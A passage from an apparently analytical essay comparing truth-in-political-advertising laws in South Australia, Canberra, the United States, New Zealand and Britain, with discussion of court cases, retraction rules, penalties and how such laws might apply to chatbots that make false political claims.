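Hawker had an interest in the outcome, but his point is good. The stations required the advertiser to prove that each claim was true, whereas South Australia requires the complainant to prove that it is false. Either rule favours the side that holds the records. An opposition that cannot obtain hospital figures would struggle both to get its ad past the professor and to prove that a government ad about hospitals was false.

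A 2024 federal bill, which did not become law, would have given the adjudicator power to obtain evidence. At least three members of a panel of up to fifteen would have decided each case, and the panel's chair, a retired Federal Court judge, could have required anyone to hand over relevant documents. This power would matter even more for persuasive AI, since the company that runs a chatbot usually holds the only full record of what it told people.

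New Zealand relies partly on the advertising industry. Its Advertising Standards Authority applies a code that requires truthful presentation in political ads as well as commercial ones, but allows obvious exaggeration that is unlikely to mislead. Advertisers comply voluntarily. Ng cites two different assessments. The Australia Institute believes the system exposes political ads to serious analysis and a real threat of withdrawal, while Alan Renwick and Michela Palese, who studied election information for University College London, describe the industry body's role as marginal. The model is hard to adopt in a country where the parties won't consent, as Britain's advertising regulator found in the 1990s.

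At the other extreme, a court can wait until the election is over and then decide whether to annul it. A South Australian court annulled the 1979 election in the seat of Norwood, six years before the state adopted section 113. A Liberal ad in Italian had called the party's candidate "your Member of Parliament", although he had not been elected. The judge held that this defamed Greg Crafter, the Labor candidate, and was likely to have affected a very close result. She also relied on breaches of the rules about voting in private. In Britain, an election court removed the Labour MP Phil Woolas in November 2010 for false statements about an opponent, six months after voters elected him.

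A court that sits after the vote can hear witnesses and test documents properly, but its only remedy is to annul the election. Rau suggested a sliding scale based on the winning margin and the seriousness of the lie. Under it, a false claim that a candidate was a murderer might justify a new election if the margin was small, but a candidate who lost by 10,000 votes would have to prove a great deal. Anne Twomey, a constitutional lawyer, worries that annulling elections over false advertising would leave many results in doubt. No South Australian court has yet annulled an election under the present law because of a misleading ad. These courts are useful when an extreme lie affects a close seat, but they cannot help the voters who saw Labor's ad about Castley.

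### Whether the correction reaches the same people

Nick Tyrrell, the president of the Canberra Liberals, complained to Ng that Labor had advertised on television during the Australian Football League grand final but published its retraction on social media. The match was on 28 September, three days before the complaint about the advertisement reached the commission, so no ruling could have stopped that broadcast. A prompt ruling could have led to a correction on television, but by 17 October it was probably too late for that, because Australia's blackout on broadcast election advertising had begun at the end of the previous day.

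In South Australia, Commissioner Sherry normally writes the retraction himself, which prevents the advertiser from turning it into another attack. He requires the advertiser to publish it in the same way as the ad, so it should reach many of the same people. A party that posted a false claim on its Facebook page must retract it there. When the original method is impractical, he chooses another. If a party delivers 30,000 misleading flyers on the eve of the election, for example, he might ask for a newspaper ad, a Facebook post or a media release.

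Sam Hooper, the Liberal volunteer who helped draft complaints, described two ways around the rule. A party can advertise on the radio at peak time and broadcast its retraction at 11:59 pm, or post a retraction online and quickly bury it under newer posts. Ng recommends that a retraction run in the same time slot as the ad or, on social media, receive the same paid promotion. She would also abolish the broadcasting blackout wherever a truth-in-advertising law applies.

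Another advantage of requiring a correction to match the ad's reach is that a more expensive ad would need a more expensive correction. A party that spent $50,000 on airtime for a false claim would have to spend roughly the same again to withdraw it, while a small group that had printed a few hundred leaflets would pay very little. A former South Australian party official told Ng that retractions sent by post already deter parties, because the cost counts towards their legal spending limit.

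Even so, some voters would miss the correction and others would have voted already. An AI company could do better than a broadcaster, at least where users have accounts, because it could send the correction to each person who received the false statement. That helps only if the company finds the error before those people vote.

### Fines a party can budget for

Ash van Dijk, Labor's secretary in Canberra, told Ng that a well-funded party might regard a fine of a few thousand dollars as a small price to pay. Browne puts the spending limit in Canberra's 2024 election at $50,135 per candidate. A party could pool its candidates' allowances, so one with a full ticket of 25 could spend about $1.25 million. A fine of $5,000 would be 0.4 percent of that, and South Australia's maximum fine for a party, $25,000, would be 2 percent.

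Those calculations hold only if somebody prosecutes. South Australia has convicted people from both major parties, but after the late 1990s the commission prosecuted nobody until 2018, when it prosecuted a council candidate. A former commissioner explained in 2014 that a case could drag on, cost far more than the maximum fine and have no effect on the election. One defendant in an earlier case reportedly said that the free publicity for his ad had made his fine great value for money.

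David Gully, the former deputy commissioner, worries that without prosecutions the parties will come to see the commission as a "toothless tiger". Ng recommends larger fines, scaled to party size, and the loss of some public funding. Parties would find these penalties harder to dismiss as a campaign expense, but they would also have more reason to fight each finding, and legal arguments already delay retractions by days. It would be better to keep such penalties for cases that a court decides after the election, so that a party can correct an ad during the campaign without first fighting a large penalty.

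### Rulings as campaign material

A ruling can hurt a major party more than a fine because its opponents will publicise the ruling. Hooper told Ng that a complaint gave the media a story whatever the result, although an opponent may use the ruling against the party that loses. Three days before the 2018 election, Sherry made findings against all three leading parties, as InDaily reported, so each could accuse the others of misleading voters.

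Publicity is also the main reason that parties obey a law with such small fines, so a commissioner can't simply keep rulings quiet. He could make them harder to misrepresent by publishing his reasons. Canberra's commissioner published none in the Castley case. As Browne points out, this left it unclear whether he found the ad misleading because it misrepresented Castley's position at the time of the election, or only because it misquoted what she said in 2020. If the misquotation was the only problem, Labor could lawfully have run the ad with her exact words, even though they were four years old and she had since voted to increase access to abortion.

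A party planning its next campaign needs to know which of these it was. Reasons would also help the commissioner treat similar ads alike, and would show voters that he had found a misquotation and had not ruled on abortion policy.

Canberra's parties also objected that they could not appeal. Cox disagreed with the decision on his party's complaint, but it came so late that an appeal, had one been available, could hardly have finished before the vote. The lack of an appeal is harder on complainants than on advertisers, because an advertiser who refuses a request can make its case in the Supreme Court if the commissioner takes it there. A complainant whose case the commissioner dismisses has no similar opportunity.

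An appeal during the campaign would be useful only if it followed something like the Polish timetable, and an advertiser could use it to keep a false ad running for another two days. An appeal after the election could not help the party that lost, but it would settle the law before the next campaign. In either case, the commissioner would have to give written reasons so that a court could tell whether he had applied the right test.

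## Why American courts struck these laws down

American courts treated slow rulings and tactical complaints, which are practical problems in Australia, as constitutional defects. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech from government restriction, so a law that restricts political speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. In *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al*, Judge Arlen Beam (2014) explained that a narrowly tailored law must actually advance the interest, restrict no more speech than necessary, leave no other serious threat to the interest unaddressed, and be the least restrictive way to protect it.

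Laws in Washington State, Minnesota, Massachusetts and Ohio failed this test between 1998 and 2016. The Washington, Minnesota and Ohio laws were harder to break than section 113 because they applied only to people who knew a statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true, a standard American lawyers call "actual malice".

The case against these laws rests on four claims:

- Government should not judge political truth.
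- Answering a false statement restricts speech less than punishing it.
- The complaint procedure hurts the accused before anyone decides the case.
- Fear of a complaint stops people from saying true things.

A legislature can partly answer the two claims about complaints by designing a better procedure, but the other two claims count against almost any election truth law.

### The government as judge of political truth

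In 1991 Washington's voters considered Initiative 119, on assisted dying. A committee opposing it advertised that the measure would let doctors end patients' lives without adequate safeguards. According to PastPaperHero's *State ex rel. Pub. Disclosure Comm’n v. 119 Vote No! Comm*, a study aid for law students, supporters of the initiative complained to the Public Disclosure Commission, and the state accused the committee of breaking Washington's truth-in-advertising law for elections. In 1998 the Washington Supreme Court struck the law down. The leading opinion rejected the idea that the state has "an independent right to determine truth and falsity in political debate".

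Only three justices supported that opinion, as a lower court pointed out in *Rickert v. Public Disclosure Commission*. Justice Barbara Madsen, who agreed with the result, suggested that the state might still ban lies about candidates, because candidates have reputations to protect. The legislature followed her suggestion in 1999 and passed a ban limited to false statements about candidates.

The new law lasted until 2007. In 2002, Marilou Rickert ran for the state senate against the incumbent, Tim Sheldon, and sent voters a brochure saying he had "voted to close a facility for the developmentally challenged in his district". The commission found that Sheldon had not voted to close the facility, a youth camp called Mission Creek, and that the camp was not for people with developmental disabilities. Months after Rickert lost the election, the commission fined her $1,000.

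In *Rickert v. State, Public Disclosure Com'n* (2007), Justice James Johnson wrote that the government could not be the final arbiter of truth in political debate, whether about issues or candidates. He doubted that officials could consistently separate fact from opinion. He also objected that the governor appoints the members of the Public Disclosure Commission, who would judge what the governor's opponents said at the next election. Three justices joined him. Chief Justice Gerry Alexander supplied the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He thought the state could penalise defamatory political speech, but this law also covered statements that damaged nobody's reputation.

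Madsen dissented and called the decision "an invitation to lie with impunity". In her view, the actual malice standard already protected honest mistakes and allowed punishment for only the worst untruths. The commission's rulings would also not be final, because a speaker could appeal to the courts.

Her reply is persuasive on the facts of *Rickert*, because officials can look up how a senator voted and what a building was used for about as easily as South Australia's commissioner can look up hours of ambulance ramping. The objection about the governor's appointees is a reason to choose more independent adjudicators, though no method of appointment would satisfy someone who thinks the state should have no role. Johnson's argument is more convincing when a claim depends on interpretation, as the Initiative 119 ad did, since whether safeguards are "adequate" is largely a matter of opinion.

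### Counterspeech as the milder remedy

The Supreme Court's main modern statement on counterspeech is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which did not involve an election. The Stolen Valor Act made it a crime to claim falsely to have received a military medal, and Xavier Alvarez had falsely said he held the Congressional Medal of Honor. Six of the nine justices found the Act unconstitutional. They agreed that the First Amendment can protect false statements, but disagreed about how strictly courts should review laws that prohibit them.

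Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four justices, the largest group on the winning side but not a majority of the court, who applied strict scrutiny. Kennedy reasoned that if Congress could punish this lie, it could list subjects on which falsehoods were crimes, with no clear limit. He also wrote that "the remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true". For example, the government could publish a database of medal winners so that anyone could expose an impostor.

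Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied intermediate scrutiny, which resembles the proportionality test used in Australia and Canada. They weighed the Act's harm to speech against its benefits and concluded that Congress could have written a narrower law. Breyer also warned that a false statement in politics is more likely to change what people do, because it may win votes, but that prosecuting it is also more dangerous, because the prosecution may itself change the election result.

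States defending their election laws argued that courts should follow Breyer's opinion. When no opinion has a majority, lower courts often follow the one that supports the result on the narrowest grounds, and the states said his did. Beam rejected the argument because the Stolen Valor Act did not regulate political speech, which receives the strongest protection. Massachusetts' highest court avoided the dispute by relying on the state constitution, as State of Elections (2016), a blog at the College of William & Mary, explains.

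In *Rickert*, Sheldon and his supporters answered the brochure, and he won about 79 percent of the vote. A candidate that popular would probably have won without answering it, so the result is little evidence of whether counterspeech works in close races.

Timing is a greater difficulty. American judges often quote Justice Louis Brandeis's 1927 opinion recommending more speech over enforced silence, but he recommended it only "if there be time" to expose the falsehood through discussion. A candidate can do little about a leaflet that arrives the night before the vote. Minnesota's county attorneys argued this unsuccessfully in defence of their law.

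In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus et al* (2014), Judge Timothy Black admitted that he was not convinced counterspeech would always expose lies, and he mentioned *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that let corporations and unions spend without limit on independent campaign ads. But he reasoned that Ohio's law was no better, because its elections commission also could not reach a final decision on a last-minute ad before the vote. This is a good argument against Ohio's law, but it would be weaker in a country like Poland, where courts must rule within 24 hours.

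South Australia's usual remedy, the retraction, is a kind of counterspeech that the person who made the false statement has to pay for. An American court might object to this too. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, because it forced the papers to publish speech they had not chosen.

### The billboard in Ohio

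*Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* is the best-known of these cases. In 2010 Steven Driehaus, a Democratic congressman from Ohio who opposed abortion, was running for re-election. The Susan B. Anthony List, a group that campaigns against abortion, planned a billboard that read: "Shame on Steve Driehaus! Driehaus voted FOR taxpayer-funded abortion." The billboard referred to his vote for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Driehaus said the claim was false because the Act did not specifically set aside federal money for abortions. The group thought the Act would still fund abortion, so the dispute was partly about what counts as funding.

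Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission on 4 October. Near an election, a complaint could lead to a conviction in three steps:

1. Three members of the commission held a quick hearing and announced whether there was probable cause to believe that the speaker had broken the law.
2. If there was, the full commission held a second hearing. It had three members from each major party and a seventh from neither, and could find a violation only on clear and convincing evidence.
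3. The commission could then refer the case to a prosecutor. A court could sentence a first offender to up to six months in prison or a fine of up to $5,000.

According to DeWine, the panel did not have to hear any evidence at the first step and could go ahead without the speaker present. In this case it found probable cause by two votes to one. Driehaus then sought testimony from three of the group's officials and copies of its communications with party committees and members of Congress. His lawyer also threatened legal action against the company that owned the billboard space, which then refused to display the message even though nobody had yet decided whether it was false.

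The Federal Judicial Center's *Constitutionality of Proscriptions on False Statements About Candidates* (2023) describes the federal lawsuit, which the group filed on 18 October. Judge Black declined to intervene while the state's case was open, and the two sides agreed to postpone the commission's hearing until after the election. Driehaus lost his seat and withdrew the complaint. In 2011 Black found that there was no longer a live dispute and dismissed both the group's lawsuit and a similar one from an anti-tax group that had wanted to make the same accusation by email.

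The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 16 June 2014. According to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the groups could challenge the law without waiting for a prosecution because they had described specific statements they intended to make in future elections, the law arguably covered those statements, and one of the groups had already faced a complaint. KFF Health News' *High Court Rules Anti-Abortion Group Can Sue Over Election ‘Truth-Telling’ Law* stressed at the time that the decision did not strike the law down. The decision did, however, establish that a complaint can be an injury even if it never leads to a penalty.

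Black heard the case again and struck the law down that September. The groups told him they were claiming a right not to have the government judge whether their political statements were true, not a right to lie. He agreed, and added that the commission could easily rule, a few days before an election, that a true statement was false.

The state appealed. A federal appeals court had upheld Ohio's ban in 1991, but Chief Judge Guy Cole (2016), in *Susan B. Anthony List, et al. v. Driehaus, et al*, held that *Alvarez* had overtaken the earlier decision. The procedure had also become harsher in the meantime, because the version that the court upheld in 1991 had no public findings of probable cause. Cole accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections. The law failed because of five faults, some in its wording and some in its procedure. South Australia's section 113 shares only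 some of them:

| Fault in Ohio's law | Does section 113 share it? |
|---|---|
| A case could outlast the election | Partly. The commissioner can request a retraction within days but often takes longer |
| Nobody screened out frivolous complaints before the first hearing | Mostly not. There is no public hearing, and the complainant must supply evidence |
| It covered trivial falsehoods, such as a lie about a candidate's shoe size | No. The statement must be misleading to a material extent |
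| It covered companies that only carried the message, such as billboard owners | Mostly not. The defence for people who took no part in deciding the content will usually protect them |
| It harmed speakers who might have done nothing wrong, and gave no timely help to the victims of real lies | Partly. There is no early finding of probable cause, but help can come too late |

A state could fix much of this by redrafting, but American judges disagree about whether that would be enough. Cole's list could almost serve as instructions for a better law, whereas Beam wrote of Minnesota's law that "no amount of narrow tailoring succeeds". Ohio also defended its law poorly on appeal, arguing for intermediate scrutiny without responding to the argument that strict scrutiny applied.

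Section 113 would probably fail in an American court anyway, because it does not require fault. In *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), a Kentucky candidate had promised to take a lower salary, then withdrew the promise after learning that it might be illegal. Kentucky tried to cancel his election victory, but the Supreme Court ruled for him and said that holding candidates absolutely accountable for factual mistakes would chill political debate.

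### Complaints that silence true speech

A complaint can also affect people whose cases never reach a verdict. In October 2014 a political action committee in Massachusetts sent brochures attacking Brian Mannal, a state representative and lawyer. One said he had earned nearly $140,000 in public money representing criminals and wanted "to help convicted sex offenders". Two weeks before the election, Mannal applied for a criminal complaint against Melissa Lucas, the committee's chair. He announced it at a press conference and issued a media advisory suggesting that the brochures "could put her behind bars". The committee then held back a radio ad. Mannal won by 205 votes, and the first hearing took place in December, more than a month after the election.

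In *Commonwealth v. Lucas* (2015), the state's lawyers argued that the brochures contained only opinions, which the law did not cover, so the court could dismiss the charge and leave the law in place. Justice Robert Cordy rejected that approach, and the court struck the law down. He reasoned that even if the statements were opinions, Mannal had still used the law to keep an ad off the air before a close election, and other candidates could do the same.

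That reasoning is the best argument against relying on a careful definition of "statement of fact" alone to protect free speech. The definition protects speakers only when somebody applies it, and in Massachusetts nobody did so before the vote. Private complainants were also a large part of the problem. If a state let only an independent official start a case, candidates would be less able to threaten each other with one, although the official could also be biased.

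Requiring proof of fault does not remove the fear of a complaint, and may make it worse. Black pointed out that in Ohio, the need to establish what a speaker knew justified searches through private messages and campaign strategy. Breyer had noted in *Alvarez* that someone who makes a careless mistake may still worry that a prosecutor will call it deliberate. Section 113 avoids such searches but gives less protection to a speaker who made an honest mistake.

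Winning an appeal after the election may not help a speaker much. In one case DeWine described, the Ohio commission ruled against a trade union by four votes to three on the day before an election. A year and a half later, an appeals court reversed the decision because the union's statement was ambiguous and the union's reading of it was reasonable. Other appeals took two to three years.

The American cases are strong evidence that these laws can silence people, but they do not show how often this happens. The groups that sued were organised and determined enough to go to court, and some had long-standing objections to the laws. Ng's South Australian interviewees reported no such silencing. This is plausible, because nobody there risks prison or a public hearing a week before the vote.

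### What American law still allows

Candidates can still sue for defamation. Driehaus did, over the same accusation that the elections commission had considered. Black dismissed the claim in 2013, reasoning that linking a candidate to a mainstream political position can never be defamatory. In 2015 an appeals court called that a misstatement of the law but still ruled against Driehaus. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the court found that the group's statements were not completely devoid of truth and that the group had not acted with actual malice.

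In a defamation case, a federal court judged the truth of a disputed political statement using ordinary legal tests and ruled for the speaker. This weakens the claim that government must never judge political truth. Defamation law is still a poor substitute for an election truth law, because the case took more than four years and the law covers only statements that damage someone's reputation.

Washington rebuilt part of its system around defamation. Courts there can edit a candidate's official statement to voters if it is untrue and the person it attacks would very probably win a defamation case. This test is hard to meet. In *Reykdal v. Espinoza*, the Washington Supreme Court held that a lower court had wrongly ordered such an edit, because a public figure like the complainant had little chance of winning.

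Courts have raised the same objections to newer laws that punish false statements about candidates. In *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023), a federal appeals court found that a North Carolina law against false "derogatory reports" about candidates was probably unconstitutional, partly because the legislature had singled out damaging statements about them. Courts have applied similar reasoning to laws on deepfakes.

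Bans on lies about how to vote are more likely to survive in court. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The remark was not needed to decide the case, so it is not binding, but few lawyers expect the Court to protect a leaflet that gives the wrong polling date.

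Even these bans can be challenged in court. Minnesota passed one in 2023, and opponents sued over claims about whether people with felony convictions can vote. *Plaintiffs Response in Opposition to Defendants Motions to Dismiss and for Judgment* (2023) said they risked prosecution for arguing that the state constitution bars felons from voting until they complete their sentences. The *MVA v Ellison Johnson Brief* (2023) replied that the law does not regulate political speech and would pass strict scrutiny anyway. The challengers were still pursuing their appeal in the *Plaintiff Appellants Reply Brief* (2025). A ban on procedural lies is safest if it covers plain facts, such as polling dates, and leaves out arguments about what a constitution means, such as the one the challengers were making.

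Prosecutors have had mixed results with lies about voting. Before the 2016 election, Douglass Mackey posted fake ads telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because the prosecution had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. The court therefore did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the ads.

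### Whether AI output is protected speech

If a campaign uses a language model to write a leaflet and approves the text, the leaflet is the campaign's speech, and the cases above apply to it. The law is much less settled when a chatbot composes an answer that no human has read. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so any protection for its answers has to come from the rights of the people who build or use it.

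Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment should generally protect chatbot answers. They reasoned that developers shape these answers through training and instructions, much as a publisher shapes a reference book. They added that users have a right to receive information, and that they also use chatbots to produce speech of their own. Peter Salib argued the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). In his view, a large model can produce almost any text, and its developer usually has no particular message in mind when the model answers a question, so the answer is not the developer's speech or anyone else's.

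A developer's free-speech claim over its chatbot's output seems to depend on how much of that output the developer decided. A company that instructs its chatbot to argue for lower taxes is expressing a view, even if it leaves the wording to the model. The company is less clearly speaking when the chatbot unexpectedly invents a hospital closure. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about content moderation in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), asking whether a platform that leaves the decisions to an AI is still expressing its own judgement.

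Listeners' rights do not depend on who is speaking. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any. Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration could make a similar claim. But that person presumably wants a true answer, so listeners' rights are a better argument against banning a viewpoint than against requiring accuracy. Those rights would still matter if the government labelled a disputed claim false and kept people from hearing it.

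A federal judge in Florida faced these arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Her ruling let the lawsuit continue and does not bind other courts.

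This question affects which standard of fault a legislature could use. If a chatbot's political answers count as fully protected speech, a penalty for a false one would probably require actual malice, and the ban on negligent falsehoods that Evans and colleagues propose would be hard to defend. If the answers are not protected, or are protected only for the listener's sake, courts are much more likely to uphold a negligence standard. False claims by a chatbot that sells hats are easier to regulate because American law doesn't protect false commercial advertising.

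Fault is already an issue in ordinary defamation cases about AI. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, finding, among other things, that the company had been neither negligent nor malicious and that the journalist had not believed the claim.

### Which objections apply to AI

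The objection to letting government judge truth is stronger for AI than for campaign advertising. Ohio's commission could pressure one billboard at a time. An agency that ruled on what chatbots may say about the Affordable Care Act could change the answer millions of people receive, and a governor who appointed its members would have a strong reason to care who they were. A rule could reduce this danger by covering only claims that officials can check against a record, such as how Sheldon voted. An honesty rule might reduce it further, because an examiner could find that a chatbot had contradicted its own beliefs without taking an official position on abortion funding.

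Counterspeech is a weaker remedy when the speaker is a chatbot. Sheldon could answer Rickert's brochure because he could get a copy. A candidate cannot answer a false claim made in a private conversation, and a voter who believes the claim has no reason to look for a reply. A court applying strict scrutiny would still ask whether the state could make counterspeech possible without punishing anyone. The state might, for example, require companies to let researchers and rival campaigns question their political chatbots and publish the answers. This would restrict speech less than a ban, but it would not reveal what a chatbot says when it tailors its arguments to a voter's personal details.

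The damage a complaint does before a verdict should be easier to avoid with AI, at least for large developers. An examiner can test a model months before an election, and a developer does not have to abandon a campaign to answer questions about the results. A small campaign that runs its own chatbot would be in much the same position as Lucas. Its opponents could also coax the chatbot into saying something false and then file a complaint about it. An adjudicator would need to see the whole conversation and dismiss such complaints privately before the campaign had to respond.

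For a company that fears complaints about its chatbot, the easiest way to avoid penalties for false political statements is to make the chatbot refuse political questions. Users would then lose true answers along with false ones. When Lucas's committee withheld its radio ad, other groups could still criticise Mannal. A refusal by one of the most popular chatbots would affect far more people. It would also be easier to detect than a withheld ad, because the before-and-after tests used to count a chatbot's false statements could also be used to count its refusals.

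## Why courts elsewhere have accepted narrower bans

In 1995, the Supreme Court of South Australia applied a different test from American courts and upheld section 113, even though the section lacks the fault requirement that American courts insist on. Narrower wording doesn't explain the result, because section 113 covers more falsehoods than some of the laws American courts struck down.

Under strict scrutiny, an American state must show that no less restrictive measure would protect its elections. Courts in Australia, Canada and Europe weigh how much a law restricts speech against what it achieves, a test called proportionality. American judges counted the chance to answer a false ad as a less restrictive alternative to a ban. An Australian court would count that chance against the law only if replying were a practicable way to achieve the same purpose, which it is not for a candidate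 who learns of a false leaflet on polling day.

Courts that apply a proportionality test also count modest penalties and narrow scope in a law's favor. Governments can still lose, as Canada did when its ban covered honest mistakes and as Poland did twice at the European Court of Human Rights.

### Australia's implied freedom

Australia's Constitution has no equivalent of the First Amendment. In 1992 the High Court held that because the Constitution has voters choose their parliament, it must also protect the political communication they need to do so. In one of that year's cases, the court struck down a federal ban on political advertising on radio and television during elections.

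Australia's freedom of political communication exists to protect voters' choice, so a law against deceiving voters can serve the same purpose. The freedom limits parliaments' power but gives no one a personal right to speak. An Australian court would therefore have less need to decide whether a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech, a question that divides American lawyers. It could instead ask whether the law restricted political communication.

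*Cameron v Becker*, the case about the school-closures ad, was the first constitutional test of section 113. The ad claimed that the Liberals would consider closing any school with fewer than 300 students, and that the state had 363 such schools. Rob Lucas had actually said, "we're not going to be looking at schools with three hundred students in them".

The defendant argued that the offence breached the implied freedom, and all three judges disagreed. Justice Olsson, with Justice Bollen agreeing, called the section "manifestly proportionate" to the aim of keeping factual claims in election ads accurate. Justice Lander accepted that the section interfered with free speech but thought it went no further than necessary. The High Court had not yet settled on a test for such laws, so he considered the tests its members had suggested and found that the section would pass all of them.

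### Whether section 113 would pass today

The High Court has since settled on a more demanding test. In *McCloy v New South Wales* (2015), which upheld limits on political donations, a majority adopted a structured form of proportionality that later cases refined. A court first asks whether the law burdens political communication and whether its purpose is compatible with representative government. If the answer to both is yes, it asks three more questions:

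1. Is the law suitable, meaning that its methods have a rational connection to its purpose?
2. Is it necessary, or is there an obvious and practicable alternative that would achieve the same purpose with less effect on speech?
3. Is it adequate in its balance, so that the burden is not out of proportion to the benefit?

Kieran Pender, an Australian human rights lawyer, has doubted that *Cameron* still settles the matter, because it long predates this test. The decision also came from a state court, so it does not bind the High Court.

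Hill and colleagues reply by applying the newer test to section 113. They think it easily passes the early questions. The burden is real but small, since the section applies only to factual claims in advertisements. Its purpose was also recognised as early as 1912, when Justice Isaacs of the High Court wrote that parliament could guard voters against "fraudulent misrepresentation".

Suitability is also less of an obstacle in Australia than it would be in America. Judge Beam required Minnesota to show that its law actually advanced the state's interest. That would be hard to show for section 113, because nobody has measured whether it makes ads more accurate. An Australian court asks only whether the law's methods can achieve its purpose, and fines and retractions plausibly can.

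The necessity test is harder to meet. Parliament could limit the section to the campaign period, but Hill and colleagues answer that voters form their preferences over a much longer time. They are more worried about publishers, because the section applies to anyone who "permits" publication, which can include the television station or newspaper that carries a party's ad. Parliament could exempt publishers from the fine but still let a court order them to withdraw the ad, and voters would lose very little protection. If the threat of a fine makes publishers reject political ads, the section might also fail the balancing test.

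The existing good-faith defence for publishers reduces this risk but does not remove it. Suppose a rival party's lawyer writes to a newspaper the day before publication, enclosing figures that seem to contradict an ad. The editor then has a reason to doubt the ad and can no longer be sure of the defence, so the safest response is to drop the ad. A party could also send such letters about accurate ads.

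Section 113 would probably survive a constitutional challenge, and the exemption that Hill and colleagues propose would make that more likely. They complain that Australian politicians routinely drop proposals for such laws because they wrongly believe that no version could be constitutional.

### The federal ban of 1984

The federal parliament passed a ban in 1983 and repealed it in October 1984, after it had been in force for about eight months. The courts had little to do with the repeal, as they did not recognise the implied freedom until 1992. The Joint Select Committee on Electoral Reform had called for repeal in August 1984. According to the Susan McKinnon Foundation report, the committee was concerned about legislative interference, the difficulty of separating facts from predictions and opinions, the effect on publishers and the misuse of interim injunctions.

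An interim injunction is a court order that stops someone from acting until the court can hear the case in full. It usually preserves the position for a few months, but in the last week of a campaign it decides the matter, because the ad is no longer useful by the time of the hearing. A party with a weak complaint could have used the 1984 law to get an injunction quickly and keep a true ad off the air, much as Brian Mannal's complaint did in Massachusetts thirty years later.

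These were predictions about how the law would work. The next federal election took place in December 1984, after the repeal, so the ban never operated during a general election.

Even so, South Australia's parliament took the objections seriously. Greg Crafter, who lost Norwood in 1979 before a court annulled the result, introduced its Electoral Bill in May 1985. Section 113 covers only statements of fact and gives publishers a defence. Parliament later let the Supreme Court order an ad's withdrawal, but only if the electoral commissioner applied. Zali Steggall's 2021 federal bill would have let other people go to court too, which would have brought back some of the danger the 1984 committee had identified, though judges could have quickly dismissed frivolous cases.

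### The 2024 bill and its successors

Labor promised in 2022 to pass a federal truth-in-advertising law before the next election. The *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024* reached parliament on 18 November 2024. It used section 113's core wording and covered ads, pamphlets and other material that already had to carry an authorisation.

In *Govt’s election deepfake ban to ‘languish’ until 2026*, Brookes describes how the bill would have worked. The panel of adjudicators would have made initial decisions within two days and could have asked an advertiser to change or remove material. Only the Federal Court could have enforced such a request, with fines of up to $330,000, about thirteen times South Australia's maximum for a party. The bill exempted opinion, satire, art, academic work, professional news media and private or parliamentary communications. It would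 also have abolished the broadcasting blackout in the last three days of voting.

The ban would not have taken effect until 2026, so it would not have covered the 2025 election even if parliament had passed the bill quickly. Steggall accused the government of leaving the bill to "languish" because it did not want anyone to stop its own lies. She had some grounds for suspicion, since a companion bill on donations and campaign spending, introduced on the same day, became the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Reform) Act 2025* on 20 February. The truth bill lapsed when parliament dissolved on 28 March.

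According to The Nightly's *MP Zali Stegall makes bid against political deepfakes and campaign disinformation*, the government has since given a different reason, the Australian Electoral Commission's fear of losing its reputation for impartiality if it clashed with the parties. The panel would have acted independently but sat inside the commission, and voters might well have missed the distinction. This is a reasonable argument for housing the panel elsewhere but a weak one for having no law, particularly since South Australian voters' trust in their own commission rose between 2018 and 2022.

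Federal law still contains no general ban on false political advertising, but independents have kept proposing one. In July 2025, Steggall, Kate Chaney and Senator David Pocock brought the government's abandoned bill back to parliament (Browne, 2025). Pocock's version, the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2025 (No. 2)*, was still before the Senate that November. In June 2026 Steggall tabled another bill, her fifth attempt since 2021. The Point's *Without these laws our democracy is broken* (2026) reports that it would create an Independent Political Advertising Standards Board, which directly answers the government's objection about the electoral commission. The Daily Aus' *The push to make it illegal to lie in political ads* points out that the bill cannot pass without the government's support.

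New South Wales is in a similar position. The petition for a state law forced a parliamentary debate in November 2026, but *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (The Point, 2026) reports that neither major party committed to one before the election next March. Jenny Aitchison, a Labor minister, cited practical problems that a parliamentary committee had identified in 2024. The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, which backed the petition, but its account of the parties' positions is specific enough to trust.

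### Personal and political lies in Britain

Section 106 of Britain's Representation of the People Act 1983 covers only false statements about a candidate's "personal character or conduct", and in 2010 the High Court had to decide what "personal" meant.

Phil Woolas won Oldham East and Saddleworth by 103 votes over Elwyn Watkins, a Liberal Democrat. Woolas's campaign material claimed that Watkins had courted Muslim extremists who advocated violence, had refused to condemn them, and had broken a promise to live in the constituency. The election court found all three claims unlawful and removed Woolas from his seat. He asked the High Court to review the decision.

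In *R (Woolas) v Parliamentary Election Court*, the judges upheld the findings on the two claims about extremists, so Woolas still lost, but they overturned the finding about the promise. Saying that a candidate broke a promise to voters suggests that he is untrustworthy, but the judges classed it as a statement about his political conduct. Otherwise almost any attack on a candidate's politics would also count as an attack on his character, since most such attacks imply that he is dishonest or a hypocrite.

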